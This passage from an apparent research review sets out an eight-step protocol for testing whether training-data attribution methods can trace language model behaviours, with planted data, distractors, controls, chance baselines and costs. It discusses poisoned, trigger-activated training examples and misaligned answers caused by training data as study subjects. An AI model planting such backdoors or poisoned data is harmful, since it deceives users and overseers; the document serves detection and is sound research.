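Nautiyal ends the BehaviorTrace study with a checklist for testing attribution in reinforcement learning. It has six items:

- Compare the method with a ranking by gradient size that ignores the behaviour.
- Compare chance, the best attainable score and the intended threshold before committing to the threshold.
- Check that the stored gradients cover the parameters and tokens involved in the behaviour.
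- Build the target from places where the behaviour occurs in the model's own responses.
- Compare the method with a ranking by fluency, and control for fluency in the results.
- Use several training seeds and several samples of responses.

The checklist doesn't mention distractors, word searches or natural behaviours. It also leaves out the removal test, although Nautiyal ran one. The other studies fill these gaps, and together they suggest a test in eight steps:

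| Step | On the checklist? | Other cases behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the behaviour and the use of the ranking | Partly (how to build the target) | Li and colleagues |
| 2. Plant data that vary in wording, redundancy and concentration | No | Yu and colleagues |
| 3. Retrain without the plant, and without random data | No | Li and colleagues, Rosser and Lee |
| 4. Add distractors | No | Yu and colleagues, Jiao and colleagues |
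| 5. Run word-matching, representation and target-free controls | Partly (gradient size and fluency) | Jiao and colleagues |
| 6. Compute chance and the best attainable score, then set a threshold | Yes | – |
| 7. Repeat over seeds | Yes | *MathaMAGICal* (2026) |
| 8. Finish on a natural behaviour | No | Ladhak and colleagues, Rosser and Lee |

The check on stored gradients belongs before any scoring.

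### Defining the behaviour and planting the data

The experimenter first expresses the behaviour as a number and decides what the ranking will be used for. The use determines how to score the ranking. For example, success in the top ten suits a ranking that someone will read, while recall at the cut-off suits one used to choose data for deletion.

The measurement should cover only the part of the response that shows the behaviour. Li and colleagues found that the best measure can differ between methods. Reporting each method's best result would favour methods that come in many versions, so it is safer to choose the measure using one planted behaviour and test it on another.

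A test with only one kind of plant covers only one kind of cause. Suppose an experimenter invents 30 facts and divides them into six groups of five. The groups differ in how many documents teach each fact (1, 10 or 50) and in whether those documents share or avoid the wording of the test question. This takes 610 documents. The experimenter should report the six groups separately, because the facts with 50 documents account for 500 of the 610 and would dominate an overall score.

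The test should also vary how concentrated the planted cause is. For example, a habit might come from 100 strong examples in one version of the data and 2,000 faint ones in another. Bouadi and colleagues controlled the severity of each flaw in their artificial tasks. When they traced the matching behaviour, scores tended to rise with severity (a rank correlation of at least 0.63), although some comparisons may have had only four levels.

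The experimenter should also compare the planted examples with ordinary ones for length, loss and gradient size, and rewrite them if they differ greatly.

### Confirming the cause and adding distractors

The experimenter next trains the model on three versions of the data: all of it, all but the plant, and all but an equal number of random examples from outside the plant. The runs should use the same seeds and number of training steps, as in the retraining by Bouadi and colleagues. If the behaviour disappears only when the plant is missing, the answer key identifies a real cause.

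Removing random examples from the whole training set gives a baseline that a ranking has to beat, but it can't confirm the cause of a behavior. When Rosser and Lee removed a random half of their data, about half of the financial advice remained. To confirm the cause, they removed all 6,000 examples of financial advice, and the rate of misaligned answers fell to zero.

If the behaviour survives without the plant, as many unsafe replies did in the test by Jiao and colleagues, the answer key is missing other causes. The experimenter should then choose a behaviour that the starting model doesn't have. If the behaviour disappears without the plant, a second comparison can show whether a ranking picks out the planted examples that matter most. The experimenter retrains one model without the half of the plant that the method ranks highest and another without a random half, then compares the two.

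Distractors should resemble either the question or the plant, but not cause the behaviour. They should also be about as long as the planted documents, because averaging gave an advantage to the very short distractors that Yu and colleagues used. The experimenter then has to check that the distractors don't cause the behaviour. Li and colleagues did this by removing all 500 examples that had the trigger in the inactive context, and the attack still succeeded as often as before.

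### Running the controls

BM25 and representation similarity show whether a search could find the planted examples. Gradient size and each example's own loss are controls that don't use the target, so they show whether the planted examples stand out regardless of it. A language model that reads each document is also worth including, since it may find recognisable planted examples more reliably than any attribution method.

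Another useful control is to give the method the wrong behaviour. Li and colleagues did this with the right answer, as described earlier, and also with questions that lacked the trigger. This table gives the AUPRC for the poisoned examples, where a random ranking scores about 0.10:

| Question and answer traced | TracIn, raw score for the answer | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, planted answer | 0.87 | 0.49 |
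| Trigger, right answer | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| No trigger, planted answer | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| No trigger, right answer | 0.17 | 0.08 |

TracIn did best by far when both the question and the answer matched the planted behaviour. Its score of 0.31 without the trigger suggests that it could also find some of the poisoned examples from the wrong answer alone. The results for representation similarity depended entirely on whether the question contained the trigger.

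### Chance, the best attainable score and a worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter plants 100 examples in a training set of 10,000 and measures precision at 100.

A random ranking has an expected precision of 0.01, because on average one of its top 100 examples is planted. It has four or more planted examples in its top 100 only about 2 per cent of the time. The highest attainable precision is 1.00 if every example has its own attribution score, but it can be much lower if examples share scores. Suppose the software computes one gradient for each batch of ten examples, and the 100 planted examples are all in different batches. A perfect ranking of the batches would put 1,000 tied examples first, of which only 100 are planted, so its expected precision would be 0.10. A threshold of 0.20 would then be impossible to reach.

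Now suppose each example has its own score and the results are:

| Ranking | Precision at 100 | Planted examples found |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution method | 0.40 | 40 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.38 | 38 |
| Chance | 0.01 | 1 |

The method scores 40 times as high as chance, but this is not strong evidence that it can trace the behaviour, because gradient size scores 38 times as high as chance without using the behaviour at all. The method achieves 39 per cent of the possible improvement over chance (0.39 out of 0.99), but only 3 per cent of the possible improvement over gradient size (0.02 out of 0.62).

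Even that small lead could be luck. Suppose both rankings find the same 30 planted examples, but the method also finds 10 others that gradient size misses, and gradient size finds 8 that the method misses. If each of these 18 were equally likely to go to either ranking, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 8 would occur about four times in five.

The result gives no good evidence that the method traces the behaviour. It also doesn't prove that the method measures only gradient size, because the two rankings might find different planted examples. If they shared only five, they would find 73 between them, and the method would be detecting something that gradient size misses.

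To test whether gradient size explains the method's success, the experimenter can pair each planted example with an ordinary one of almost the same gradient size and count how often the method ranks the planted example higher. A rate near 50 per cent would suggest that gradient size does explain it.

Both rankings would have passed a threshold of ten times chance. A better rule is to require the method to beat the best control by a margin chosen in advance, where the control's score plus that margin is below the best attainable score.

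### Repeating the test and moving to a natural behaviour

If a method and a control are equally good, the method will still win on every seed one time in eight with three seeds, and one time in 32 with five. Each repetition should include new training, new rankings and new removals, because scoring the same model again doesn't show how much the result depends on the training run.

Studies differ on how stable the rankings are. *MathaMAGICal* applied the MAGIC method while a model was acquiring a capability and found that rankings of individual training examples did not carry over from one run to another, though patterns for whole families of examples did. Using the influence function, Bouadi and colleagues found much more stable rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.85 for single tasks and 0.91 for types of task. If individual rankings change from run to run but group rankings don't,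 the experimenter should report results for groups, such as all the documents from one source.

The last step applies the same methods to a natural behaviour, preferably one that can be reduced by removing a known set of training examples. When Ladhak and colleagues removed about 23,000 training summaries that their name detector had flagged, the share of new summaries with names absent from the source fell from 18 to 7 per cent. A method that failed on this problem had therefore missed examples whose removal would have reduced it. Rosser and Lee had no similar reference for most of the habits they studied, which makes their methods' failure harder to interpret.

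The experimenter should also test unrelated abilities after each removal. Ladhak and colleagues used ROUGE-L to measure how closely the new summaries matched human ones. The score fell from 44.5 to 42.5 after they removed the 50,000 examples chosen by their own method, CEA, and to 41.2 after they removed those chosen by TracIn. Removing TracIn's examples therefore harmed the summaries more, and it barely reduced the errors.

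### Testing whether the order of methods transfers

To test whether results on the planted behaviour transfer to the natural one, the experimenter ranks the same methods on each behaviour and reports the rank correlation. Both rankings should use the same measure. Recall won't work because the training examples responsible for a natural behaviour aren't known. The experimenter can instead measure how much further the behaviour falls after removing a method's top examples than after removing random ones.

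The results of Ladhak and colleagues allow a rough version of this calculation, although they used AUPRC for the planted errors and retraining for the natural ones. Only BM25 and BARTScore swapped places, so the two orderings agree on five of the six pairs of methods and disagree on one, which gives a Kendall's tau of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Much of this agreement comes from CEA, which had corrected summaries that the other methods lacked. Without CEA, the orderings agree on two of the three pairs, and tau falls to 0.33. A method that is certain to come first or last can make transfer look better than it is, so experimenters should also report the correlation without it.

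Comparing only a few methods can't give strong evidence. Five methods have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orderings, so two unrelated orderings have a 1 in 120 chance of agreeing perfectly. The last column of the next table shows the largest number of pairs on which two orderings can disagree while the probability of agreeing at least that closely by chance is still no more than 5 per cent.

| Methods | Possible orderings | Perfect agreement by chance | Disagreements allowed |
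|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 6 | Even perfect agreement is too likely |
| 4 | 24 | 1 in 24 | 0 of 6 pairs |
| 5 | 120 | 1 in 120 | 1 of 10 pairs |
| 6 | 720 | 1 in 720 | 2 of 15 pairs |
| 7 | 5,040 | 1 in 5,040 | 4 of 21 pairs |

Adding several versions of gradient similarity would increase the number of possible orderings without adding much evidence, because similar methods tend to succeed and fail together. Testing on several pairs of planted and natural behaviours would help more. If no method beats random removal on the natural behaviour, as with most of the habits Rosser and Lee studied, the order of the methods is mostly noise and the correlation means little.

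### Costs, and what to drop on a small budget

Most of the cost comes from training. With five attribution methods, three controls and three seeds, the full test needs 66 training runs:

| Stage | Versions of the training data | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the cause | Full data; without the plant; without random examples; without distractors | 12 |
| Removal test on planted data | Without the top examples of each of eight rankings | 24 |
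| Natural behaviour | Full data; without random examples; without the top examples of each of eight rankings | 30 |

Computing the scores can also take a lot of processor time or money. The main set of attribution experiments by Yu and colleagues took about 2,400 hours on single high-end graphics processors, though it covered many versions of the data. For one behaviour and 378,000 preference pairs, Goodfire put the cost at about $30 for its probe, $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model judge. Word searches take very little computation, and measuring gradient size takes almost no extra computation once the gradients have been calculated.

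If the budget is small, the experimenter can first drop the 24 removal runs on planted data, because the answer key can score those rankings without retraining. The experimenter can also plant fewer kinds of data and test fewer methods. Nine runs are enough to compare three datasets with three seeds each: the full data, the data without the plant, and the data without randomly chosen examples. Adding distractors requires only extra text and three more runs, and calculating the chance score and the best attainable score requires only arithmetic. Dropping any of these would save little and make a high score hard to interpret.

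The experimenter can test the natural behaviour with only the full data, a random removal and the best method's removal. This takes nine runs in addition to the 12 for the cause and distractors, so the smaller test takes 21 runs instead of 66. It would still test whether the chosen method works outside the planted data, but the experimenter couldn't calculate a transfer correlation.

The linear datamodeling score is optional here, since the test already measures the removals that matter to the user. Vary and colleagues have published the outputs of their retrained models for three standard tasks, so a researcher who still wants the score can compute it for a new method without training on all the subsets again. For a new task, their error bounds imply that halving the error takes about four times as many runs with their noise correction, compared with eight times as many with ordinary averaging.
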